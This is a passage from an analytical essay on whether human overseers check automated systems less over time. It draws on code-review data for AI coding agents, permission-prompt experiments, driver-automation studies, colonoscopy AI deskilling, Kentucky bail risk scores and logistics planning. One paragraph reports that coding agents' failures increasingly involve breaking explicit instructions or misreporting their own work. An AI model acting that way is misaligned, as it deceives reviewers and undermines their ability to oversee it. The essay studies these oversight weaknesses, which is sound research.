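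These percentages count reviews, and a pull request can receive several. According to *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), developers merged 6,774 of the 11,048 closed agent pull requests in AIDev's more popular repositories, or 61%. That is far above the approval rate in either half of Yu's data, partly because many reviews contain only comments. About 61% of reviews in the first tenth neither approved nor requested changes, compared with 52% in the last tenth. Most of the rise in approvals therefore came from a drop in the share of comment-only reviews.

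The approval rate per review depends on how many rounds of review the work needs. A pull request that draws two rounds of comments and then an approval adds one approval in three reviews. If the agent gets it right after one round of comments, the same pull request adds one in two. The approval rate rises even though the reviewer has accepted the same change with the same care. But fewer rounds would also tend to shorten the delays, and the delays grew, so this cannot be the full explanation.

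### Did reviewers become more lenient with everyone?

To check whether reviewers had become easier on all code, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same repositories. The approval rate for agent-written code rose from 30.7% in January 2025 to 41.7% in July. Over the same period, the rate for human-written code fell from 37.8% to 29.1% in June and 22.2% in July, though the July figure comes from only 207 reviews.

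General leniency is therefore a poor explanation. The comparison doesn't establish much more than that, because the same divergence would appear if the agents had improved. It also uses monthly averages rather than following individuals, and only 26 reviewers had enough agent reviews in both periods to be compared with themselves.

Human-written pull requests are also hard to match with an agent's. For 2,194 of the 3,760 agent pull requests sampled in *VeeReview*, the same repository had no eligible human-written one, so the repositories that allow a comparison may be unusual. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a later analysis of the same reviewers, reports no directional change in approval of human code, whereas the earlier paper reports a decline. Either result is evidence against reviewers becoming more lenient toward all code.

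The results for individual agents are much less certain than the overall rise:

| Agent | Reviewers | Change in approval (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 241 | +9.1 | +5.8 to +12.3 |
| Devin | 95 | +3.8 | −0.8 to +8.3 |
| Codex | 51 | +1.8 | −6.4 to +9.6 |
| Cursor | 18 | −1.4 | −14.8 to +10.3 |

Only Copilot's interval excludes zero. For the other three agents, the data are compatible with no change, but also with a rise of 8 points or more. Eighteen reviewers are too few to tell whether people became complacent about Copilot but stayed alert to Cursor.

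Yu and colleagues also looked at people who had reviewed more than one agent. Among those with enough reviews, approval rose by 9.8 points for Copilot, 9.4 for Codex and 8.7 for Devin. It fell by 10.3 points for Cursor, but the data for Cursor were very limited. They attribute the similar rises to a change in the reviewers, since an improvement in one agent would have raised only that agent's approval rate. But they acknowledge that all four agents received updates during 2025. If those updates made the agents better in general, several approval rates would also have risen together.

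Their attempt to separate experience from calendar time has a similar weakness. For each reviewer, they fitted a model that predicted approval from the number of earlier reviews and the date, and only the number of reviews seemed to matter. But a reviewer's count and the date always rise together, and a median of 17 reviews per person is little data for separating the two effects.

### Three explanations

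Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise. One is justified updating: the agent has improved, or the reviewer has learned how good it is and where it fails, so she needs to check less. Another is workload, where she has more changes to review than time to review them. The third is habituation, a weakening response to a prompt or warning that is repeated many times. All three predict more approvals, so the approval rate cannot decide between them. They differ on other points:

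| | Justified updating | Workload | Habituation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where checking falls | On work the agent does well, or where errors are cheap | On busy days, for human code too unless reviewers ration their attention | On whatever people see most often, even if it is risky |
| Faults that get through | Few, or minor ones | More when the queue is long | More as repetitions add up, even with an unchanged agent |
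| What restores checking | Signs of new errors | A shorter queue | A break, or a request that looks different |

The explanations can also combine. A reviewer who has rightly learned that an agent's tests are reliable may be the first to skip checking them when her queue grows, and after a few months she may do so out of habit.

**Justified updating** has some support from evidence that agents improved. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions recorded between September 2024 and April 2026, some of them from an early release of *SWE-chat*. They found that the rate at which agents departed from what developers wanted fell over time. But they could count a departure only when the developer objected to it in the conversation, so the rate would also have fallen if developers had stopped checking.

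The mix of failures also changed, with a larger share involving the agent breaking an explicit instruction or misreporting its own work. An engineer who has learned to skim the agent's summaries will struggle to notice a false one. Even if she is right that the agent fails less often, her way of checking may no longer work for the failures that remain.

People who know a task well also delegate more of it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which Claude rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. A typical prompt from an expert led to 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. Anthropic could verify success in 15% of novices' sessions and in 28% to 33% of sessions by intermediate or more expert users. Delegating more to an agent can therefore be a sign of skill. The ratings measure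 knowledge of the task, though, and someone who has used the agent many times may still be new to a particular kind of work.

Developers who know a project better seem to check agents' work more closely during review. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) compared core and peripheral developers in 6,819 accepted agent pull requests. Core developers engaged more deeply in reviews and suggested alternative solutions, while peripheral developers tended to merge even when verification was incomplete. But experience with a project may have little to do with experience using an agent, since someone can use an agent a great deal without working much on the project.

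**Workload** could explain the longer delays, since a median wait of 13.5 hours looks more like time in a queue than careful reading. The delay also includes nights and weekends, and it is measured from when the pull request was opened, so a second or third review of the same pull request counts as a long delay even if the reviewer responds promptly. Yu and colleagues found almost no correlation between delay and approval (0.08, not statistically significant). The correlation would probably be stronger if queue pressure were the main cause of the extra approvals.

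In the survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers who found it more of a burden to monitor an agent and handle its interruptions were more likely to say they accepted code they didn't fully understand. The survey cannot establish which came first, because someone who doesn't understand the code will also find monitoring it demanding.

### Do fewer comments mean less scrutiny?

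Yu and colleagues favour **habituation** as the explanation, specifically "reflexive habituation under growing workload". Their main evidence is the fall in comments. They argue that reviewers who had learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect as deeply as before. They also found that the more a reviewer's approval rate rose, the more their comments tended to fall (a correlation of −0.556). Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those whose rate hardly changed wrote about as many as before.

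The first step of the argument has a gap. A reviewer who correctly believes that errors have become rarer has less reason to inspect each change, so she would inspect less even if her increased trust were justified. The same rule for when a check is worthwhile applied earlier to the engineer's dashboard. Better code would also give her less to comment on, even if she read all of it.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because people mostly comment on code they are not yet ready to approve. Suppose, as an extreme case, that approving reviews contained no inline comments. In the first tenth of reviews, 72.1% were not approvals, so those would have averaged 1.40 comments each. In the last tenth, 57.6% were not approvals. If those also averaged 1.40 comments, the average over all reviews in that tenth would be 0.81, close to the 0.79 that Yu and colleagues observed. The rise in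 approvals would then account for nearly all of the drop in comments, with no change in how much reviewers commented on code they did not approve.

Some approvals include comments, so the real overlap must be smaller. Still, the fall in comments partly reflects the same change as the rise in approvals. Counting comments only in approving reviews, or only on faulty changes, would be more informative.

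The content of the comments did not deteriorate either. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang analysed 10,104 inline comments from the same group of reviewers. Average length was 17.6 words in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last. Reviewers' vocabulary remained as varied, and they referred to particular files and functions and asked for something specific as often as before. Yu, Liu and Zhang had expected reviewers who slipped into routine approval to write shorter and vaguer comments, and they present the result as a correction to the idea that language gives early warning of careless review.

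Yu, Liu and Zhang found that each reviewer's comments changed over time more than they would have if the same comments were randomly reordered. The changes differed between reviewers, so one might become terser while another moved from commenting on naming conventions to commenting on tests. These changes could come from habituation or from working on a different part of the project. They call the rise in approvals small and concede that better agent code may have contributed to it.

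Developers can also use comments on an agent's pull request to steer the agent, which has no equivalent in ordinary review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) separates these comments from other human review. A developer who tells an agent "use the existing date parser" is instructing it, much as she would in a chat, and she can stop repeating the comment once it is in the agent's standing instructions.

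The comment data therefore do not favour habituation over justified updating as clearly as Yu and colleagues suggest. They acknowledge that they lack a measure of the agents' code quality over time. They nevertheless recommend rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals, which could be worth doing whichever explanation is right.

### When the fault is known

Researchers can make up for the missing quality measure by planting a fault. Anthropic commissioned such an experiment before it made auto mode the default. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers to do coding tasks with Claude Code and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more earlier prompts.

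Better code cannot explain this decline, because the planted command was dangerous whenever it appeared. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people, and those who got through more than 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. The testers also worked in an artificial environment on projects that were not their own, so they had nothing to lose from a bad command and little reason to read the prompts. And the company was arguing for replacing manual approval with its own classifier, so it had an interest in people scoring poorly.

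About 83% of the dangerous commands got through even at the start of a session, so habituation during the session can account for only a small part of the failure. The decline also may not be habituation in the strict sense. Fifty harmless prompts are evidence that the next one will be harmless too, and the reviewer in the earlier calculation stopped checking after 49 clean results. Someone who stops reading the prompts because she expects them to be safe will miss the same dangerous command as someone whose attention has dulled.

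Real users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which suspects that many of them click without reading. The figure would be just as high if people read every prompt and 97% were safe. Their responses to the plans that Claude Code sometimes presents before starting work are more informative. Users reject 39% of these plans, so people who approve individual commands without checking them evidently still examine some of what the agent shows them. We would expect this selectivity if users had good reason to trust the agent more on some things than others, although a user may also reject a sound plan because she has changed her mind about what she wants.

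For finished code, Yu, Liu and Zhang suggest that the cleanest test would be the rate of defects found after merging, which AIDev does not record. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann and colleagues measured something close to this by running an automated security scanner on the code before and after each commit (a saved set of changes). Commits introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when the agent had written more than 99% of the code, compared with 0.15 when human and agent had shared the writing. Users also kept 65.0% of what the agent produced when it wrote nearly everything, compared with 55.9% when the writing was shared.

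Baumann and colleagues note that the higher share could reflect better work by the agent or less scrutiny by the user. Less scrutiny is the more worrying possibility given the vulnerability counts, but the projects people hand over entirely may also be harder to secure. The sample consists of early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the logging tool. Sessions in which the agent wrote nearly everything grew from under 20% of all sessions in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months, so any lapse in checking them now affects much more code.

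## What happens to attention and skill after months of assistance?

An engineer who approves more of an agent's code after a year may be checking it less closely. She may also have become worse at judging the code she does check. A trust questionnaire would not measure either change, and researchers cannot tell the two apart from approval records because both let faults through.

One way to tell lapsed attention from lost skill would be to give a reviewer a change with a planted fault, warn her that something is wrong with it, and let her take as long as she likes. If she finds a fault she would ordinarily have missed, her attention had slipped. If she can't find it but could have a year earlier, she has lost skill, which researchers call deskilling: the loss of the ability to do or judge a task unaided after long use of assistance. The difference matters because a warning can restore attention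 within a minute, while lost skill takes practice to rebuild.

### Why monitoring is hard

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how automation could weaken both attention and skill in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a widely cited paper on industrial process control. Designers automate most of a job and leave a human operator to do what they could not automate. The operator gets little practice at the work but must take over when something goes wrong. The rest of the time, the operator monitors a process that rarely needs intervention, which is exhausting. Bainbridge concluded that automation increases an operator's need for training. She also observed that the first supervisors of an automated plant had learned their skills by running it manually, which their successors would not have done.

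People get worse at monitoring even within a single session. In experiments in the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Later researchers found this decline, known as the vigilance decrement, in many other monitoring tasks. Rest restores much of the loss, so the decrement alone can't explain why someone checks an AI system's work less in her twelfth month than in her first.

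The rarity of faults is a more lasting problem. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target, the searchers missed a much larger share of targets if few images contained one. An overseer would face the same difficulty as her system improves. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes, 50 of them wrong, and she catches 80% of the faults, so 10 get through. If the agent improves until only 10 changes in 1,000 are wrong, but she catches only half of those because they are so rare, five get through. The agent's errors have fallen by 80%, but the number reaching the product has fallen by only 50%.

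A lower catch rate also weakens the case for checking. If the engineer catches half of the faults instead of 80%, the threshold calculated earlier for an agent with a 1% error rate rises from about 25 hours to about 40. She may then check less because her checks find fewer faults, even though more careful checks would still find them.

### Attention in partly automated cars

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by car insurers, has worked with MIT's AgeLab to record how drivers' behaviour changes over a month of using partial automation. Partial automation steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over.

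IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) covers ten volunteers who drove a Volvo S90 with the Pilot Assist system. After a month of using it, they were more than 3 times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start of the study, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. IIHS calculated these figures after finding errors in the original video coding and having all the Volvo footage recoded.

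The exact ratios are uncertain because there were only ten drivers. The ratios also don't show how common the behaviour was, since 17 times as likely could mean a rise from 1% of the time to 17% or from 0.1% to 1.7%. IIHS links the change to growing trust, but its figures measure reliance rather than trust.

For some drivers the change may take much less than a month, or may not depend on experience at all. IIHS described a study of 29 Volvo drivers in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), and Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) published it in full as *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*. The car's software changed twice during the three years of data collection, so the drivers were split into three groups. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with Pilot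 Assist than without it. Two groups, of ten drivers each, became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third group, of nine, was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout the month.

The nine drivers had the newest software, including updated attention reminders, and the researchers had chosen people who drove a lot on highways, where the system works best. Reagan and colleagues suggest that frequent driving in those conditions may have made them distracted sooner. They compared the first two weeks with the last two, so they would have missed a change that was complete after a few days. A flat record over the month therefore does not rule out an effect of experience on these drivers, nor does it show that they were attentive.

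In a separate study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Tesla's Autopilot monitored attention only with a sensor that detected turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected none, the car displayed a reminder. If the driver didn't respond soon enough, stronger alarms followed, and eventually the car slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, roughly one every three miles. In about half of these cases, they had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently weren't moving it enough.

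From the first week to the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalations to stronger alarms fell by 64%. Around the time of each reminder, drivers looked away from the road, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more often than before. They had learned how quickly they needed to respond, and a small nudge of the wheel was enough, so the drop in escalations doesn't show that they had become more attentive. The averages also hide large differences between drivers, since one person accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

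The drivers responded to the reminders faster over time, so this was not habituation in the usual sense, which would have weakened their responses. They got better at producing the signal the car measured, but that signal was a poor indicator of whether they were watching the road. A company that requires reviewers to tick a box before each merge could have the same problem.

These people were ordinary drivers. Their own safety was at stake, which usually isn't true for a code reviewer, and they still didn't stay attentive. Laboratory researchers have found complacency in experts too, so professionals may well become less attentive, but we can't tell from these studies by how much.

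### Colonoscopy without the AI

Endoscopists, the doctors who perform colonoscopies, are much closer to expert overseers. They move a camera through the bowel and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI detection system marks suspicious spots on the screen, and the doctor decides whether each one is a real growth. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better prevention of bowel cancer. When the AI is off, the rate measures how well she performs unaided.

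*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) used this measure at four Polish centres that began using a detection system in late 2021. The centres were in a randomised trial, so doctors had the system on some days and not on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. It left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the system. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

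Before AI was introduced, these doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 examinations without AI (22.4%). Chance alone is unlikely to explain this drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). In a model that adjusted for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma after the introduction were 0.69 times the odds before (95% interval 0.53 to 0.89).

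The size of the drop varied greatly between centres. The later rates in this table, and the intervals for Centres 2 and 4, follow from the counts that Budzyń and colleagues report:

| Centre | Before AI | After AI, on days without it | Change (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 | −17.4 to +0.6 |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 | −10.3 to +8.7 |
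| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 | −21.4 to −2.8 |
| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 | −11.9 to +4.2 |

Only Centre 3's interval excludes zero, and the intervals overlap so much that the true change could have been the same at every centre. Detection fell most at the two centres where it had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which a more typical period follows an unusually good one. Among the doctors, too, the group that started higher fell further. The rate for the five women fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the rate for the 14 men from 25.2% to 22.4%.

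Doctors did not appear to miss more of the most dangerous growths. They found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per examination in both periods, and cancer in six examinations before and eight after. But such findings are rare, so the study could easily have missed a real change in either direction.

### Was AI the cause?

In a commentary quoted in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, Omer Ahmad of University College London called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. Other experts were less sure that AI caused the decline. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused it.

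Patients in the later period were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and more of them were men. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the higher share of men and the greater use of sedation should have raised detection. However, adenomas are less common in younger people, and sedation made no significant difference in the study's data. The researchers' stronger argument is that adjusting for the measured differences moved the odds ratio only from 0.70 to 0.69. Zhou (2025) writes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a critical summary of the study, that unmeasured differences probably remain. For example, the reason for the examination was unknown in 37% of cases.

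Doctors may also have been busier. The number of examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterward. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the doctors may have had less time or been more tired.

The increase in diagnostic colonoscopies may overstate how much the workload grew. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Because Budzyń and colleagues counted only diagnostic examinations, some of the increase probably replaced screening work that their figures left out. These waiting-list patients may also have been less urgent cases than those the centres had been seeing, with fewer adenomas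 to find.

The results on AI days are consistent with that explanation. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, still below the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier, though the difference was not statistically significant. In randomised trials, AI raises detection by about 8 points on average. If the doctors had lost 6 points of unaided performance and AI had added its usual 8, detection on AI days would have been slightly above the old level. Detection would fall on both kinds of day if there were fewer adenomas to find, or if the doctors searched less carefully even when the AI was on.

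Osmani also questions whether doctors with more than 27 years of experience could lose skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues chose the short window to limit the influence of other changes over time, and they argue that such experienced doctors' skills would be unlikely to change much within it. This argument strengthens Osmani's objection, because if the doctors' skills are that stable, AI probably didn't erode them in three months either, and a change in how carefully they searched becomes more plausible.

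Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori later described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for high-quality clinical studies to determine whether the effect is real. They were replying to several letters about the study, including one with the same title by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025).

### Two studies that found no decline

The most direct contrary evidence comes from Norway. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Their measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

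| | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after against before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

A drop as large as the one in Poland looks unlikely for the experienced doctors, but the interval doesn't rule out a smaller one. The result for the less experienced group is harder to interpret. Three of its seven doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and less experienced doctors may still be improving for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a loss of skill.

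The Norwegian and Polish results do not necessarily conflict. When their unaided work was compared, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear after AI is removed. Their study also excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, which a hurried search could be more likely to miss. If the Polish doctors were missing mainly small adenomas, that would fit their stable detection rate for advanced ones.

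AI also had no significant effect on the experienced Norwegian doctors' detection while they were using it. Pedersen and colleagues think some may have been reluctant to use it effectively. Doctors who pay little attention to an assistant are unlikely to become dependent on it. Yuichi Mori is an author of both studies, so the disagreement isn't simply between rival research groups.

A Japanese study is closer to the Polish one in design, because its doctors performed examinations both with and without AI throughout. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 colonoscopies at a single centre over three years, matching patients examined with AI to similar patients examined without it. The study involved 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). In examinations without AI, doctors who had started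 with a detection rate of at least 25% continued to improve, and the others showed no significant change.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this reassuring but notes that some of the researchers had helped develop the AI system. Three years is also long enough for doctors to improve with practice, which could offset any harm from AI.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out a less reassuring result in the same data, which is that doctors found significantly more invasive cancers in the patients examined without AI. They suggest that AI may draw doctors' attention away from dangerous growths and toward trivial ones. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues answered that the cancers averaged about 20 mm across, so AI would have made little difference to finding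 them. They think unmeasured differences between the groups more likely explain the result.

That is a reasonable defence of the AI system, but it weakens the evidence that the doctors kept their skills. If matching did not make the two groups of patients comparable, changes in the patients over three years could also have hidden a change in the doctors' skills. Okumura and colleagues advise caution and say existing studies of deskilling differ too much to support firm conclusions.

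There is even less evidence from other specialties. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. For radiology, Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. That result doesn't show whether months of AI use change how well radiologists read scans without it.

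### Lost skill or less effort?

Budzyń and colleagues use the word "deskilling" in their title, but their explanation is mostly about effort. They suppose that people who become used to AI support are less motivated, focused and responsible when they have to decide without it. Withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out, would have helped test this. Shorter inspections would have suggested less effort. Inspections of the same length that found less would have made lost skill more plausible, though a doctor can also spend the same time looking less attentively. The Polish data did not include withdrawal times, which Zhou considers an important gap.

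Eye movements provide some indirect evidence. In another letter published alongside van de Sande and colleagues, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which AI assistance reduced how far endoscopists' eyes travelled across the image. They infer that doctors wait for the AI's markers instead of searching systematically. But the experiment measured what doctors did with the AI on, and this habit could explain the Polish decline only if it persisted when the AI was off.

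Van de Sande and colleagues think doctors may have redirected their effort. When a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and can concentrate on something else. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning each frame for growths and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this shift harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI fails or is unavailable, for example through scheduled periods of work without it. The Polish data can't confirm this account either, since Budzyń and colleagues did not measure where the doctors directed their attention.

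The colonoscopy studies therefore establish neither lost skill nor lower effort. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell, but a change in patients could explain some or all of the drop. If AI contributed, less careful searching is a better explanation than lost skill. It could develop within three months, and it would fit the absence of a clear decline in Norway after doctors stopped using AI. To settle the question, researchers would need to assign some doctors to work with AI and others without it, record how they search, and test both groups on the same examinations before and after.

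Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports a survey in which 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Actual skill loss may take much longer than three months to appear. Qazinform's *AI tools may weaken professional skills over time, studies suggest*, citing *Nature*, describes a study of accountants who had relied on automated software for more than a decade. When they no longer had the software, many had forgotten how to do certain routine tasks. This is closer to strict deskilling than anything in the colonoscopy data, since forgetting how to do a task is different from not trying hard at it.

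People who start their careers with AI may never acquire the skill. In a randomised study by Anthropic that Qazinform also describes, 52 software engineers completed a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz about what they had learned, those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, and the others averaged 67%. The assistant users had particular trouble identifying and diagnosing errors, a skill that reviewers of agent-written code need.

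A single task can't establish what happens over months, but the result illustrates Bainbridge's concern about the supervisors who come after the first generation. An engineer who has only worked on a codebase through an agent may be approving changes that she never learned to judge. Comparing her first month with her twelfth would show no loss of skill, because she had little of it at the start.

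## When do experts come to rely on a system less?

People do not always rely on a system more the longer they use it. Developers approved more of their agents' work as they gained experience, and many drivers paid less attention to the road. But after Kentucky made a risk score part of every bail decision, judges followed its recommendations somewhat more often for a while, then drifted back towards their old practice.

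### Kentucky's bail reform

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge can release the defendant without payment or set money bail, a sum that must be paid for release. A pretrial risk assessment helps the judge decide by estimating how likely the defendant is to commit a new crime or miss a court date.

Kentucky's actuarial score used a fixed formula to turn facts about a defendant into a level of risk. It did not learn from new cases, so it was much simpler than a coding agent. But the judges were like expert overseers because they knew the task, were responsible for the outcome and could reject the recommendation.

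A 2011 law made the assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision. Judges were now supposed to release defendants with low or moderate risk without money bail unless they saw a reason not to. The law changed the recommendation that came with the predictions, but not the predictions themselves.

Release without money bail rose at first, but The Intercept (2020) reports that more than half of the initial gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. Even at first, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose only from 63% to 67%, according to the American Constitution Society (2018), a US legal organisation. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the share would have risen by 37 percentage points. The median judge released only 37% of these defendants without money bail, overruling the default about two-thirds of the time.

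The overall release rate is higher than 37% because defendants who can pay their bail are also released. The rate is a poor measure of reliance because a judge who ignores the recommendation and sets a bail the defendant can afford adds as much to it as a judge who follows the recommendation.

### Did the judges lose trust?

Bail records show what judges did but not why. The judges may have tried the score, seen it fail and stopped trusting it. They may also never have trusted it, or they may have believed its predictions and had other reasons to set bail.

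Judges could lose trust in the score only if they had trusted it at first, and the early rise in releases is weak evidence that they did. The predictions did not change when the law took effect, so judges had no new reason to think them accurate. Something else must have changed their decisions, most likely their sense of what the state expected. That kind of influence can fade once a rule is no longer new, especially if nobody enforces it. The Intercept found no oversight of how Kentucky's judges used the scores and no penalty for ignoring them.

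Experience could still have worn down whatever trust there was, because a judge sees a lopsided sample of outcomes. She will probably hear about it if someone she releases commits a crime, but many of the releases that go well may pass without her noticing. When she jails someone the system recommended releasing, she never finds out whether that person would have returned to court without incident.

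The running tally described earlier illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose 90% of recommended releases turn out well, and a failure weighs three times as much as a success. A judge who saw every outcome would settle at a trust of 0.75, while one who heard about every failure but only a third of the successes would settle at 0.50. The reverse happens to a code reviewer who stops checking.

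Incentives could produce the same decisions with no change in trust. Suppose a judge accepts the score's estimate that a defendant has a 10% chance of committing a crime if released. Release is the better choice when that chance, multiplied by the harm of the crime, is less than the harm of jailing him until trial. If the crime would do five times as much harm as the detention, she should release anyone whose risk is below 20%, including this defendant. But Kentucky's judges are elected, and if the prospect of bad publicity makes the crime weigh twenty times as heavily as the detention in her mind, her threshold drops to 5% and she sets a bail he can't pay, even though she still believes the 10% estimate.

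Differences between judges help somewhat in choosing among these explanations. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. The area a judge represented, her age and her previous occupation all helped to predict which group she fell into.

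A judge's previous occupation was settled before she saw her first score, so it can't be a result of experience with the tool. This suggests that some judges were already reluctant to rely on the tool when they started using it. Judges often departed from a recommendation because they gave more weight than the tool did to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. The weight they gave to seriousness fits the incentive account well, because a judge who fears the consequences of a mistake will worry most about defendants accused of serious crimes. However, the characteristics of judges that Anwar and colleagues observed left half of the variation unexplained, and differences in what each judge had experienced could account for some of it.

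Judges' reluctance to follow the recommendations does not seem to have made anyone safer. Judges who followed them at a high rate released more than three times as many defendants as judges who followed them at a low rate, yet the share of defendants who reoffended did not differ between the two groups. If both groups handled similar cases, the stricter judges were jailing people with no measurable benefit to public safety.

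The most plausible explanation for Kentucky is that few judges had much trust in the score to lose, and that the law led them to follow it more often until its effect faded because nothing sustained it. The statewide figures can't confirm this, because they combine judges who changed their practice with judges who retired or joined the bench in those five years. A record of each judge's decisions before and after a released defendant committed a crime would help most. If the judge overrode the score more often afterwards, even for minor charges, loss of trust would become a more plausible explanation. An increase only for serious charges would point more towards fear of blame.

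### Overriding a correct plan

Experts can also override a system they have come to trust. *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) describes logistics professionals who did this with an AI planning system they had worked with for several years, some of them since its introduction. Kahr interviewed these professionals, who included truck drivers, and worked with colleagues to group recurring ideas from the interviews into themes, a method called thematic analysis. The logistics company DB Schenker supported the research.

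The experts came to trust the planning system over time even though they could clearly point out its imperfections. An expert who knows that the system underestimates loading times at one depot can correct those plans and accept the rest, so a familiar flaw causes her fewer problems than an unfamiliar one. In Lee and See's terms, her trust has gained functional specificity, and she may trust the system more overall because she knows which plans to correct.

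Interviews are a good way to learn why people act as they do, but a less reliable record of change. Someone who now trusts the planner may remember her early doubts as stronger or weaker than they were. People who never got used to it may have left the job before anyone could interview them. The interviews alone also can't establish how often the experts changed a plan.

One established reason experts changed plans was to protect their colleagues' well-being, even when they knew the system's decisions were correct. For example, a plan might deliver every load on time at the lowest cost but give the same driver the hardest route for the fourth day running. The dispatcher might accept the planner's estimates of time and cost but still give the route to someone else, because the planner doesn't account for the driver's well-being.

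Override rates don't separate these decisions from distrust. Suppose a dispatcher changes 12 of every 100 plans, four because they contain mistakes and eight because they would exhaust a driver. If the planner improves and makes only one mistake per 100 plans, she will still change nine. Its mistakes have fallen by 75% but her overrides by only 25%, so a manager watching the override rate might conclude that she is slow to trust a better system. If the company instead changed the original planner to spread out the hard routes, her overrides would fall from 12 to four with no change in her trust or the number of mistakes.

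This also makes the engineer's record harder to interpret. She might reject an agent's working code without expecting the agent to fail, either because a junior colleague needs the practice or because the team has agreed to retire that part of the product.

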